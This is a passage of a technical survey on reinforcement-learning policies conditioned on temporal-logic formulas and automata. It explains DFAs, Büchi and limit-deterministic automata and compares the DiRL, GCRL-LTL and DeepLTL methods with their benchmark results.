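# Conditioning goal-conditioned reinforcement-learning policies on automata and temporal logic specifications

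## Tasks that unfold over time, and the automata that track them

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. An agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains a single controller for many tasks. The user chooses a task at runtime and gives the controller a description of it, called the goal, along with the agent's observations. Traditionally the goal is a state to reach, such as a position on a map. Researchers have recently extended the idea to tasks with ordered steps and prohibitions, such as "go to the blue zone, then to the green zone, and never touch yellow on the way". They write these tasks as formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of events, or as finite automata, which are diagrams of states joined by labelled transitions.

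Tasks can also be specified in plain English, which large language models have made popular. Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, object that English is ambiguous, so nobody can say precisely what the agent's task is, let alone prove anything about it. They prefer automata, partly because anyone who can follow a flow chart can follow an automaton. Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DEEPLTL*, add that software can already translate many English instructions into formal languages, so users need not always write the logic by hand.

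### Policies, goals and the limits of a target state

The usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states S, actions A, a transition function giving the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy π maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….

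A goal-conditioned policy maps a state s and a goal g to a distribution over actions, so one neural network can behave differently for different goals. In the standard version, the goals are themselves states. *DISCOVER* (2025), a paper on learning from rare rewards, uses a reward of −1 at every step until the agent reaches a state that counts as achieving g. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023) uses a reward of 1 when s = g and 0 otherwise. In both cases, the reward depends only on the agent's current state.

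Whether an agent has completed the task "blue, then green, never yellow on the way" depends on the path it took as well as its current state. An agent standing in the green zone has finished if it passed through blue first and avoided yellow. If it came straight from the starting point, it has not begun the task, and if it crossed yellow, it has failed for good. The state is the same in all of these cases, so no target state or set of target states can tell them apart. A user could give the policy "blue" as a goal, wait, and then give it "green". This gets the order right, but the user has to keep track of the task, and a policy trained only to reach green has no incentive to avoid yellow.

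### Propositions and temporal logic

Tasks are written in terms of atomic propositions, which are basic true-or-false facts about the environment, such as "the agent is in a blue zone". A labelling function L maps each environment state to the set of propositions true there. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes L as a bank of event detectors. The methods below assume that L is given and correct, which is easier to arrange in a simulator than on a robot. As the agent moves through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, L produces a sequence of labels L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂) and so on, and the task is a condition on that sequence.

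LTL states such conditions. Its formulas combine propositions with the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), and with operators about time. Jackermeier and Abate give the standard definitions, which read as follows for an infinite sequence of labels:

- X φ ("next") holds if φ holds from the following step onwards.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds from some step j, which may be the present one, and φ holds at every step before j.
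- F φ ("eventually") is short for true U φ: at some step, now or later, φ holds.
- G φ ("always") is short for ¬F¬φ: there is no step at which φ fails.

So F blue is the task of reaching blue, and G ¬yellow the task of never touching yellow. The task in the example becomes

¬yellow U (blue ∧ (¬yellow U green)).

Read from the outside in, the formula requires the agent to avoid yellow until a moment when blue is true, and from that moment to keep avoiding yellow until green is true. It is an instance of the template ¬p₁ U (p₂ ∧ (¬p₃ U p₄)), from which Jackermeier and Abate sample many of their test tasks. The formula also settles two points that the English sentence leaves open. The agent may pass through green before it reaches blue, but that visit does not count. Once it has reached blue and then green, it may enter yellow as often as it likes.

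The running example assumes that at most one colour is true at a time. If the three zones overlapped, an agent that stepped directly into the overlap would satisfy the whole formula at once, even though yellow is true there, because "until" requires ¬yellow only at the steps before the last one. Allowing at most one colour at a time leaves four possible labels: blue, green, yellow, and blank for open ground.

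### The task as a four-state machine

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of a finite set of states Q, a finite alphabet Σ of symbols, a transition function δ that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol, an initial state, and a set of accepting states. It reads a finite sequence symbol by symbol and accepts the sequence if it ends in an accepting state. Here the symbols are the four labels, and the running example needs four states:

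| Current state | blank | blue | green | yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀: blue still to come | q₀ | q₁ | q₀ | fail |
| q₁: green still to come | q₁ | q₁ | done | fail |
| done (accepting) | done | done | done | done |
| fail (rejecting) | fail | fail | fail | fail |

Once the automaton reaches "done" or "fail", it stays there. In *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues (2025) call this kind of automaton a "plan DFA". Its final states are all dead ends that mark either success or failure. LTL describes infinite sequences, but a finite automaton is enough here because any sequence that satisfies this formula does so by some finite step, and nothing afterwards can undo it.

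An agent's path might produce the labels blank, green, blank, blue, blank, green. The automaton starts in q₀ and stays there through the first three labels, including the early green. Blue moves it to q₁, the next blank leaves it there, and the second green moves it to "done". A second path might produce the labels blank, blue, blank, yellow, green. Blue again moves the automaton to q₁, but yellow moves it to "fail", where it stays after the final green. A checker that looked only for blue followed later by green would accept this second path.

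### Putting the automaton into the state

The automaton's current state supplies the history that the environment state lacks. Adding it gives the product MDP, whose states are pairs (s, q). From (s, q) the agent takes an action, the environment moves to some s′ according to its usual probabilities, and the automaton moves to q′ = δ(q, L(s′)). The next pair depends only on the present pair and the action, so the task is Markovian again. For example, an agent midway between the blue and green zones should turn towards blue in (s, q₀) and towards green in (s, q₁). A policy based only on s would have to treat both cases the same way. Jackermeier and Abate point out that a policy over pairs needs no memory, and that in practice nobody constructs the product. Instead, the program stores the current q and updates it with each new label.

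In the 2025 paper, Yalcinkaya and colleagues give a reward of 1 when the automaton enters its accepting state, −1 when it enters its rejecting state, and 0 at every other step. This reward states the task well but is hard to learn from, because everything the agent does before the end earns zero, whether or not it helps. Even for ordinary target states, *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* describes training on such a reward as "largely devoid of learning signals", and the problem is worse for a sequence of steps. If an untrained agent had a one in ten chance of reaching the next required colour before it touched yellow, it would complete the running example once in a hundred episodes and a task of four such steps once in ten thousand. It would also receive −1 often, and the quickest way to avoid that penalty is to stand still.

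In *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023) get more training data from each episode. Because the automaton, unlike the environment, is fully known, they can take a recorded trajectory and work out what the automaton would have done from other starting states. A walk from open ground to green that achieves nothing from q₀ ends in acceptance when relabelled as though it had begun in q₁, so the learner can use it to learn how to finish the task. Other researchers add intermediate rewards, split the task into levels, or begin training on short tasks and gradually lengthen them.

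### Tasks that never end

Some tasks never end. A patrol robot may have to keep visiting the blue and green zones forever. In LTL this is GF blue ∧ GF green, meaning that at every moment, the robot will still visit each zone in the future. Or the robot may have to eventually stay in the blue zone forever, which is FG blue. No finite sequence of behaviour can prove that the robot has satisfied or violated either formula, so a DFA, which accepts or rejects finite sequences, cannot represent them.

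A Büchi automaton can track a task that never ends, such as patrolling between blue and green. It has the same parts as a finite automaton but reads infinite sequences, and it accepts a sequence if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. Three states are enough for the patrol task. In state 0 the robot must reach blue next, and in state 1 it must reach green. Blue moves the automaton from state 0 to state 1, and green moves it from state 1 to state 2, the accepting state. From there it goes to state 1 if the next label is blue and otherwise to state 0. Each visit to state 2 marks a completed round, so the automaton accepts only if the patrol continues forever. If the robot must also avoid yellow, yellow leads from every state to a non-accepting state that the automaton can never leave.

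FG blue is harder, though it looks simpler, because no deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy it. The standard proof is by contradiction. Suppose one did, and let its input be all blue. This sequence satisfies the formula, so the automaton must enter an accepting state after finitely many symbols. If the next symbol is instead a blank, followed only by blue, the sequence still satisfies FG blue, so the automaton must enter an accepting state again. Inserting another blank after each such visit, forever, produces a sequence with infinitely many blanks, which violates the formula. But the automaton enters accepting states infinitely often on this sequence, so it must accept it.

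Fully nondeterministic Büchi automata, which may have several next states for one symbol, cover all of LTL. But Esparza, Křetínský and colleagues (2017) recall in *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* that these automata cannot be used for computing with probabilistic systems such as MDPs, and that Courcoubetis and Yannakakis introduced the limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) as an intermediate model. An LDBA has two parts. The second part is deterministic and contains all the accepting states, and a run that enters it never leaves. In the form that reinforcement learning uses, the only nondeterministic choices are jumps from the first part to the second. These jumps, called ε-transitions, consume no symbol. Every LTL formula has an equivalent LDBA, though in the worst case its size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

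Voloshin and colleagues describe the LDBA for a task of this kind, using yellow instead of blue. The automaton stays in state 0 whatever label it reads, but it may jump at any time to state 1, which is accepting. It remains in state 1 as long as each new label is blue, and any other label sends it to state 2, a dead end. In the product MDP, the jump becomes an extra action that changes q but not s. Taking it commits the agent to staying in blue from then on. An agent that jumps before reaching the zone fails at once, and one that never jumps gets no credit for being there. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) notes that turning the jumps into actions preserves optimality, which is a large part of why LDBAs suit this field.

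For these tasks, the usual reward is 1 for every visit to an accepting state. The discount factor then needs care. Voloshin and colleagues construct a case in which ordinary discounting favours a policy that might visit accepting states often over one that is certain to keep visiting them, but less often.

### What a finite automaton can count

Over finite sequences, DFAs can express every condition that LTL can, and some that it cannot. Yalcinkaya and colleagues give the example of requiring that a light switch be toggled an even number of times. A DFA for this needs two states, "even" and "odd", and each toggle moves it from one to the other. No LTL formula over finite sequences expresses the condition.

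The reason is that LTL on finite traces cannot express every task a DFA can track. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2014), in *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring*, note that LTL on finite traces has the power of first-order logic, which is strictly less than that of regular expressions, and regular expressions describe exactly the languages DFAs accept. *A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety languages* (2022) states that LTL over finite words corresponds to counter-free automata. In a counter-free automaton, if reading a word several times in a row returns the automaton to the state it started from, reading the word once does too. Two toggles lead from "even" back to "even" but one does not, so the automaton is not counter-free and LTL cannot express the task.

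The example requires counting only because the vocabulary has no proposition for "the light is on". With one, an LTL formula could refer to the light directly. If an agent succeeds on first reaching an accepting state, the task also needs a finishing event, since zero toggles is already an even number. "Ring the bell after an even number of toggles" works. Ringing in the "even" state leads to success and ringing in the "odd" state leads to failure, so the automaton again has four states. Tasks like this are rare in the experiments, where it matters more often that DFAs cannot represent endless tasks. LDBAs can represent both kinds of task, since any DFA can be rewritten as an LDBA.

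### One specification or many

Most work that combines LTL with reinforcement learning trains an agent for one formula. In model-free learning, the agent has no model of the environment's probabilities. Jackermeier and Abate trace the use of LDBAs in this setting to a 2018 method by Hasanbeig and colleagues, and list many later methods with better guarantees or faster learning. All of these methods produce a policy for a single, fixed specification. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) also distinguishes this work from attempts to learn one policy that can handle tasks not seen in training.

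With a single formula, the product MDP is nearly sufficient. The automaton never changes, so the program can number its states and give the policy the current state's number. Over many episodes, the policy learns to head for green in state 1. With many formulas, a state number no longer has a fixed meaning. State 1 of the next user's automaton may stand for "magenta still to come", or for a situation that no training task contained. Yalcinkaya and colleagues point out that the agent cannot be given the right memory in advance, because it is unclear which parts of the history will matter until the task arrives. Training on every task is also infeasible, since the task sets in Vaezipoor and colleagues' experiments contain up to 10³⁹ distinct instructions.

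So the policy must receive a description of the task itself. Training draws a specification φ at random from a distribution and looks for the policy that, given φ, has the highest average probability of satisfying it. The main test is zero-shot performance, meaning success on specifications outside the training set with no further training. Early multi-task work, from 2018, combined policies for subtasks and could not handle a formula that contained an unfamiliar subtask. Yalcinkaya and colleagues stress in 2025 that a temporal task changes as the agent makes progress, whereas the target state in ordinary goal-conditioned learning stays the same until the agent reaches it. In the running example, once the agent has been to blue, the remaining task is "reach green and avoid yellow", and the description that the policy receives has to change accordingly.

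### Three places to test it

Three simulated environments recur in the experiments. Vaezipoor and colleagues introduced LetterWorld and ZoneEnv, and FlatWorld comes from Voloshin and colleagues. The details here follow the versions that Jackermeier and Abate use.

LetterWorld is a 7 × 7 grid. The propositions are twelve letters, each placed on two random squares, so 24 of the 49 squares carry a letter and most tasks can be completed in several ways. The agent sees the whole grid from its own position and moves up, down, left or right. If it walks off one edge, it reappears at the opposite one. Control is trivial, and the difficulty lies in choosing a route.

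ZoneEnv is closer to robotics. A simulated robot steers and accelerates continuously on a walled plane with eight circular zones, which it perceives through lidar-like distance readings and other sensors. The robot and zones start at random positions, and the episode ends with a penalty if the robot touches a wall. The zones come in four colours, blue, green, yellow and magenta, so the running example is a ZoneEnv task without any changes.

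FlatWorld is a two-dimensional square, 4 units on a side, in which the agent moves in one of eight compass directions at each step. Leaving the square ends the episode with a penalty. Unlike in other environments, the coloured regions overlap, so several propositions can be true at once and a task may require the agent to reach a place that is, for example, both red and magenta. A method that assumes at most one proposition is true at each location will have trouble here.

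### Path, formula or automaton

Researchers have tried three ways of representing the remaining task for the policy. One is to compute a path through the automaton to acceptance and give the policy the steps of that path, either one at a time or as a sequence. Another is to give it an encoding of the LTL formula, rewritten after each observation. The third is to embed the whole automaton as a vector and give the policy that vector as its goal.

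## Planning a path through the automaton and handing its steps to a goal-conditioned policy

A path through the automaton breaks a temporal task into short ones. In the running example, the path from q₀ to q₁ to "done" has two steps: reach blue while avoiding yellow, then reach green while avoiding yellow. Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2024) observe that every change of state in a DFA has this form, which they call a reach-avoid task. To move from q to q′, the agent must eventually produce a symbol that leads to q′, and until then it must avoid every symbol that leads to any state other than q or q′. A path gives a list of these tasks to complete in order, called a reach-avoid sequence. A policy that can do each task can follow the path without any representation of the temporal logic.

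Hierarchical methods divide the work between a planner, which deals with the automaton, and a policy, which deals with the environment. These methods build the automaton, give each edge a weight that is lower the better the policy can carry it out, and search for a path to acceptance with a low total weight. They then pass the policy one edge at a time, moving on whenever the automaton changes state.

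The running example has only one path worth taking, but "visit blue or magenta, then green" has two. Suppose the policy reaches blue with probability 0.9 and green from there with probability 0.5, while it reaches magenta with probability 0.7 and green from there with probability 0.7. The chance of completing the task is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 through blue and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 through magenta, so magenta is better even though it is harder to reach. Shortest-path algorithms add edge weights instead of multiplying probabilities, so an edge with success probability p is usually given the weight −log p. With natural logarithms, the path through blue has a total weight of about 0.80 and the path through magenta about 0.71. An edge that always succeeds has zero weight, and an impossible edge has infinite weight.

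### DiRL: a separate policy for each edge

*Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to robots with continuous states and actions. Users of its system, DiRL, write tasks in a small language with four constructions: achieve a condition, do a task while keeping a condition true, do one task after another, and do one task or another. DiRL turns the specification into a graph, which serves as the automaton. The vertices are regions of the environment, and each edge is the subtask of getting safely from one region to the next. The graph has no cycles, so DiRL cannot handle endless tasks.

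One DiRL example takes place in a building with nine rooms. The agent starts in the bottom-left room and must go to either the top-left or the bottom-right room, and then to the top-right room, without touching an obstacle. The graph has four edges, two for each route. The specification does not describe the walls, and no path leads directly from the bottom-right room to the top-right one. DiRL detects this by training a policy for that edge and measuring how often it succeeds.

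A simple procedure would be to train a policy for every edge, estimate the success rates, and run Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest paths. Jothimurugan and colleagues see two problems with it. It wastes training on edges that no good path uses, and it does not settle where training for the later edges should begin. A policy for leaving the top-left room should practise from the spots where the agent actually enters that room, because it may perform badly from unfamiliar ones. DiRL therefore combines the training with the search:

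1. It takes the unprocessed vertex with the cheapest known path from the start. If this vertex completes the task, DiRL stops and returns the policies along the path.
2. Otherwise it runs those policies and records where in the region the agent arrives.
3. For each edge that leaves the vertex, it trains a neural network to reach the next region safely from those arrival points. It estimates the network's success probability p, sets the edge's cost to −log p, and goes back to the first step.

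DiRL trains each edge at most once, and only when the search needs its weight. Dijkstra's algorithm is guaranteed to find the shortest path when edge weights are fixed, but in DiRL an edge's weight depends on how the agent reached it, so the search order is only a heuristic. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that if the chosen path has total weight c, the agent satisfies the specification with probability at least e⁻ᶜ. This bound is the product of the success probabilities along the path. The true probability can be higher, because an agent that leaves the path may still satisfy the specification by another route.

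An experiment in a sixteen-room building used five specifications that chained together one to five copies of the nine-room pattern. None of the five competing methods handled any specification beyond the second. DiRL learned all five, and the number of training steps it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges. It also learned to make a simulated robot arm approach a block, grip it, lift it and carry it to a target, which the competing methods failed to do.

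DiRL assumes that training can restart from any state the agent has already visited. This is easy in a simulator but hard on a physical robot, although running the earlier policies again would bring the robot back to the right region. DiRL also commits to one path in advance, even when the best next step depends on where the agent is within a region.

DiRL needs new training for each new specification because its policies are not goal-conditioned. Each policy is a separate network for one edge, trained in one layout from one set of starting points. The Logical Options Framework, which Araki and colleagues published in the same year, also trains a separate policy for each subtask and combines the policies by value iteration, a standard planning algorithm. LTL-Transfer, which Jackermeier and Abate describe as a related approach, learns skills from a set of training formulas and recombines them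 to satisfy new formulas.

### GCRL-LTL: one policy for all the edges

In *Instructing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Agents with Temporal Logic Objectives* (2023), Qiu, Mao and Zhu replaced the separate networks with a single goal-conditioned policy. Their system, GCRL-LTL, trains this policy only to reach single propositions. In ZoneEnv, each training episode picks one of the four colours at random and rewards the robot for reaching it. Training uses no formulas, so there is no need to sample them from an enormous set of possible tasks. When a user supplies a formula, the planner turns it into a series of colours, all of which the policy has been trained to reach.

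To choose a path, the planner needs an estimate of how hard each edge is. The policy comes with a value function V(s, g), which estimates the discounted reward the robot will collect from state s when its goal is g. If the reward is 1 for success and the discount factor is close to 1, this is roughly the probability of success. The planner can use V to score the first edge of a path, but not a later edge such as the one from blue to green, because the robot is not yet in a blue zone when planning begins and there is no state to put into V.

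Qiu and colleagues therefore train a second network, the goal value function 𝒱(s, g₁, g₂), to estimate from state s how well the policy will get from g₁ to g₂. It learns from ordinary trajectories. If the agent started in state s₀, entered a blue zone in state s₂₀, and entered a green zone at step 50, training moves 𝒱(s₀, blue, green) towards V(s₂₀, green), the policy's value for reaching green from the state where the agent entered blue. The edge weight is −log 𝒱. If an edge joins places where several propositions must hold at once, the planner uses the worst weight among the pairs of propositions.

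The planner searches a graph derived from the Büchi automaton, whose nodes are each labelled with the goal that leads into them. If the agent can enter an automaton state through either blue or magenta, the graph contains two copies of that state, so the planner can evaluate the two options separately. Some edges require the agent to satisfy a condition on the very next step. The planner gives such an edge a weight of zero if the agent already meets the condition and infinity if it does not, because a policy trained to reach a goal eventually is not guaranteed to reach it in one step.

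For endless tasks, the planner looks for a path to an accepting state and a loop that returns to it. In a patrol between blue and green, for example, the robot follows the path once and then repeats the loop until someone stops it. The planner runs Dijkstra's algorithm once for the path and once for the loop, adds the weight of the path to five times the weight of the loop, and chooses the accepting state with the lowest total. Because five repetitions stand in for infinitely many, this can favour a plan with an easy start over one with an easier loop, even though the easier loop would be better in the long run. GCRL-LTL plans only at the start of an episode, though Qiu and colleagues suggest that a more advanced version could replan at regular intervals.

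### Avoidance at runtime

Training doesn't penalize the policy for crossing the wrong zone, so GCRL-LTL has to add avoidance afterwards. It uses the value function to detect nearby forbidden zones. V(s, yellow) is high when the policy could easily reach yellow, which usually means that yellow is close. At each step, GCRL-LTL finds the forbidden zone with the highest value. If that value is below a threshold σ, the robot continues towards its goal. Otherwise, GCRL-LTL rules out the action that leads most directly into the zone and picks the best remaining action for reaching the goal. In continuous environments, it also adds the action that leads most directly away from the zone.

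This procedure has to compare every available action, which is impossible when the robot can steer and accelerate by any amount. Qiu and colleagues solved this by first training four skills, for moving up, down, left and right, and then letting the policy choose among them.

The threshold needs tuning for each environment. The chosen values were 0.85 for ZoneEnv and 0.92 for LetterWorld, and the difference may come from the discount factors. If a policy always reaches its goal and receives its reward on arrival, ZoneEnv's discount factor of 0.998 keeps the value above 0.85 within about 80 steps of a zone. LetterWorld's factor is 0.94, so a threshold of 0.92 is crossed only within a step or two of a letter. Lowering the LetterWorld threshold to 0.80 reduced the success rate on avoidance tasks from 84.5% to 63.5%.

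### How well it worked

Qiu and colleagues compared GCRL-LTL with LTL2Action, the method of Vaezipoor and colleagues, which gives the policy an encoding of the whole formula. LTL2Action trained on formulas drawn from the basic task sets, while GCRL-LTL trained only on single goals. Both methods used the four movement skills. The table gives success rates over 1,000 episodes.

| Task | GCRL-LTL | LTL2Action |
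|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld: up to 4 sequences of up to 5 letters | 99.6% | 66.1% |
| LetterWorld: sequences of up to 15 letters | 98.6% | 47.7% |
| LetterWorld: up to 12 sequences | 99.2% | 56.7% |
| ZoneEnv: two zones in order, with one to avoid at each step | 95.8% | 93.4% |
| ZoneEnv: the same, with an extra zone to avoid | 92.8% | 34.2% |
| ZoneEnv: four zones in order | 92.6% | 6.0% |

In ZoneEnv, the two methods performed almost equally on the kind of task LTL2Action was trained on. GCRL-LTL did much better on longer or more restrictive tasks, as expected, since its policy handles only one step of the plan at a time. However, the time limits were generous. Agents had 225 time steps for the harder LetterWorld tasks, on a grid of only 49 squares, so a high success rate does not show that they took short routes.

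Qiu and colleagues compared GCRL-LTL with DiRL on a simulated walking robot in a building with sixteen rooms, some with obstacles at their centres. They used five specifications from DiRL's experiments. GCRL-LTL trained once, for 3 million steps, and its success rate ranged from 97% on the shortest task to 87% on the longest. DiRL trained for 3 million steps on each specification separately, and its success rate fell from 91% to 4% across the same tasks. Most of this gap came from the underlying learning algorithm. When DiRL used the same algorithm as GCRL-LTL, it scored between 91% and 97% on all five tasks and was slightly ahead on the four longest.

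The main advantage of GCRL-LTL was that a single policy, trained once, could be used for every task. The same policy scored between 86% and 90% on three further specifications, including an endless loop that counted as a success once the robot had completed it twice. To measure how much the planning contributed, Qiu and colleagues also had the robot follow randomly chosen accepting paths. Success dropped from 97% to 72% on the shortest of the original five tasks and from 87% to 53% on the longest, because some of the random paths led into obstacles.

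GCRL-LTL has limits that these tests do not show. Every proposition must be something the policy can reach, which excludes outside signals such as a traffic light. The system also cannot recognise an impossible task. When the formula required the agent to be in two zones at once and the zones were close together but did not overlap, the agent went back and forth between them.

### The nearest blue square

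Splitting a task into separate steps can lead to a longer route, and better training cannot fix this. For example, suppose an agent at position 0 on a line must visit a blue square and then a green one, with blue squares at −2 and +3 and a green square at +5. A policy whose only goal is blue goes to −2, because that square is 2 steps away and the other is 3. Green is then 7 steps away, for a total of 9. Going to +3 first would take only 3 + 2 = 5 steps. With a reward of 1 at the end and a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the return is 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 for the longer route and 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 for the shorter one.

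The policy has done what it was trained to do. For the goal "blue" alone, the left square is worth 0.9² = 0.81 and the right one 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, so an optimal policy always goes left. Researchers call this behaviour myopic because the agent completes the current step without regard to the steps that follow.

The planner cannot correct the mistake, because the automaton has a single edge for reaching blue, whichever square the agent uses. The goal value function does not help either, because it gives one number for the journey from blue to green, averaged over the places where the agent has entered blue, and the planner uses that number only to choose between paths. If the two squares had different names, such as "left blue" and "right blue", the automaton would have two paths. With −log 0.9ⁿ as the weight of n steps, the path through the left square would have a weight of about 0.95 and the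 path through the right one about 0.53, so the planner would choose the shorter one. The mistake arises because one proposition covers several places that are not equally good for reaching the next goal.

DiRL has a version of the same problem. It trains each policy from the points where the previous one arrives, so a policy adapts to earlier policies but never to later ones. A policy that enters a large room at the nearest corner gets full credit, even if the next subtask begins at the opposite corner.

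Yalcinkaya and colleagues built a small test of this kind in 2024 on a simplified LetterWorld grid, where the agent must visit an orange square and then a green one. The closer of the two orange squares takes the agent further from green. They argue that any method that plans over the automaton and pursues one subgoal at a time, including DiRL and GCRL-LTL, will pick the closer square. Their own policy, which receives an embedding of the whole automaton, quickly learned to take the better route. The test shows that myopia can happen and that a policy given the full task can avoid it, but because they designed the layout to produce the problem, it does not measure how much myopia reduces performance on typical tasks.

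Myopia does no harm when each proposition is true in only one small place, since the agent then has no choice about where to complete a step. This was nearly the case in the sixteen-room building, where each proposition referred to the centre of one room. Myopia also does no harm on the last step of a task, or when the nearest suitable place is also the best starting point for the next step. If the agent can always get from any place to any other and has plenty of time, myopia slows it down but does not make it fail. On one LetterWorld task in a comparison by Jackermeier and Abate, GCRL-LTL and their own method, which gives the policy the whole path, both succeeded in every episode, but GCRL-LTL took about 21 steps on average and theirs took about 12.

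The same behavior causes failures when there is a deadline or a trap. If the agent on the line had only 8 steps, it would fail every time by going left, although a 5-step solution exists. It would also fail if the square at −2 lay at the bottom of a pit. Some researchers still accept this drawback for the simplicity of single steps, and Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) returned to single steps in *One Subgoal at a Time*, with avoidance as a hard constraint in training.

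### Plans that ignore prohibitions

GCRL-LTL has a more serious weakness when a task offers several branches and some are dangerous. Its edge weights measure how well the policy reaches a goal when it is free to cross any zone on the way. Suppose the robot must reach green or yellow without touching blue. If the policy reaches green 95% of the time and yellow 85% of the time when nothing is forbidden, the planner chooses green, even if blue zones block the only route to it. The alarm switches on only when the robot is already approaching blue. It can then only steer the robot around the obstacle, if there is a way around, because green is still the planned goal. Replanning would not reliably help, since the new weights would not account for blue either. Qiu and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method.

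Jackermeier and Abate tested the problem in a worst-case ZoneEnv layout designed to expose it. The robot had to avoid blue until it reached green or yellow, and to visit magenta at some point. GCRL-LTL chose green without taking blue into account and completed the task in only 9.2% of episodes. LTL2Action, which has no planner but reads the whole formula, succeeded in 50.2%. Their own method, which considers prohibitions when it chooses a path, succeeded in 79.6%. GCRL-LTL did far better on ordinary avoidance tasks, where the robot can usually find a way around.

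The hierarchical method DiRL avoids this weakness by counting an edge as a success only if the agent reaches the next region safely. A route through a forbidden zone therefore gets a high cost, and the search favors other routes. This works because DiRL trains a separate policy for each edge under that edge's prohibitions. A single shared policy could provide equally accurate costs only if it were trained on what to avoid as well as what to reach.

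## Conditioning the policy on a whole path: DeepLTL

DeepLTL, the method of Jackermeier and Abate, trains one shared policy on prohibitions as well as goals. It gives the policy every remaining step of a path through the automaton, whereas GCRL-LTL gives only the next one. In the running example, the policy's goal from the start is "reach blue while avoiding yellow, then reach green while avoiding yellow", so it can pick a blue zone on the way to green. A value function, trained alongside the policy, scores the available paths. It has learned from episodes that ended in violations, so it gives a low score to a path that is hard to follow safely.

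The policy trains on random lists of steps and never takes a formula or an automaton as input. The automaton is used only when a user supplies a task.

### From the automaton to a list of steps

Jackermeier and Abate's code uses a program called Rabinizer 4 to turn the user's formula into an LDBA. Because the automaton has finitely many states, the agent can visit accepting states infinitely often only by going round a cycle that contains one. DeepLTL lists the ways of reaching such a cycle from the current state q. It uses depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before backing up to try another:

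1. The search extends the path by one transition and remembers where on the path the last accepting state was.
2. If the transition leads to a new state, the search continues from there.
3. If the transition leads back to a state already on the path, the path has closed a loop. The search keeps the path if the loop contains an accepting state and drops it otherwise.

For a task that can be finished, the loop is usually a single accepting state with a transition to itself, like "done" in the running example. A path into "fail" also ends in a loop, but the search drops it because "fail" is not accepting.

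DeepLTL then turns each path into a reach-avoid sequence. The automaton reads one assignment at a time, where an assignment is the set of propositions that are true at that moment. For the step from qᵢ to qᵢ₊₁, Jackermeier and Abate define two sets of assignments:

Aᵢ⁺ = {a : δ(qᵢ, a) = qᵢ₊₁}

Aᵢ⁻ = {a : a ∉ Aᵢ⁺ and δ(qᵢ, a) ≠ qᵢ}

The first set contains the assignments that move the automaton to the next state on the path, and the second contains those that move it to some other state. Assignments that leave the automaton in its current state belong to neither set.

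In state q₀ of the running example, only blue and yellow change the automaton's state, so A₁⁺ = {blue} and A₁⁻ = {yellow}. In q₁, only green and yellow do, so A₂⁺ = {green} and A₂⁻ = {yellow}. In "done", every label leads back to "done". The whole sequence is

σ = (({blue}, {yellow}), ({green}, {yellow}), (all four labels, ∅), …),

with the last pair repeating forever. When the agent enters a blue zone, the automaton moves to q₁, and the sequence from there begins with the green step.

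A neural network cannot take an infinite sequence as input, so DeepLTL cuts the sequence off after k visits to an accepting state. In the patrol between blue and green, one path cycles from state 0 to state 1, to the accepting state 2, and back to state 0. With k = 2, the truncated sequence has five steps: reach blue, reach green, see any label but blue, reach blue, reach green.

### Turning the list into a vector

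The network has to handle sets of different sizes and lists of different lengths. It gives each assignment a its own learned vector φ(a), and computes the encoding of a set A as

e_A = ρ(Σ φ(a)),

where the sum runs over the assignments in A and ρ is a small neural network. This design, known as DeepSets, gives the same result whatever order the assignments come in. For each step, DeepLTL joins the encodings of A⁺ and A⁻ end to end. It then passes the steps through a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that reads a list one item at a time and keeps a running summary. The GRU reads the list backwards, so that the next step comes last and has the most direct influence on the summary. A final network combines the summary with an encoding of the agent's observations and outputs a distribution over actions.

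Jackermeier and Abate tried replacing the GRU with a small transformer. The transformer had more than five times as many parameters but did worse on all six ZoneEnv tasks they tested. On one task, the success rate fell from 91% to 46%. They attribute this to the lists being short, usually 2 to 15 items.

The encoder's weakness is that φ treats each assignment as a unit, so nothing in the architecture connects the vector for "red and magenta" with the vectors for "red" and "magenta". With n propositions there can be up to 2ⁿ assignments, and the policy must learn what each one means. This matters little in ZoneEnv, where the zones never overlap. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, a later paper that Jackermeier and Abate co-wrote, tested DeepLTL in a simulated warehouse where an agent could carry a crate and a vase while standing in a given region. Training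 covered combinations of at most two conditions. On three tasks that required new combinations of three, DeepLTL succeeded in 4%, 11% and 12% of episodes.

### Training on random sequences

Each training episode begins with a random reach-avoid sequence of n steps. The current step, i, starts at 1. If the current label is in Aᵢ⁺, i goes up by one, and if it is in Aᵢ⁻, the episode ends with a reward of −1. Completing the last step ends the episode with a reward of 1. All other moves earn 0.

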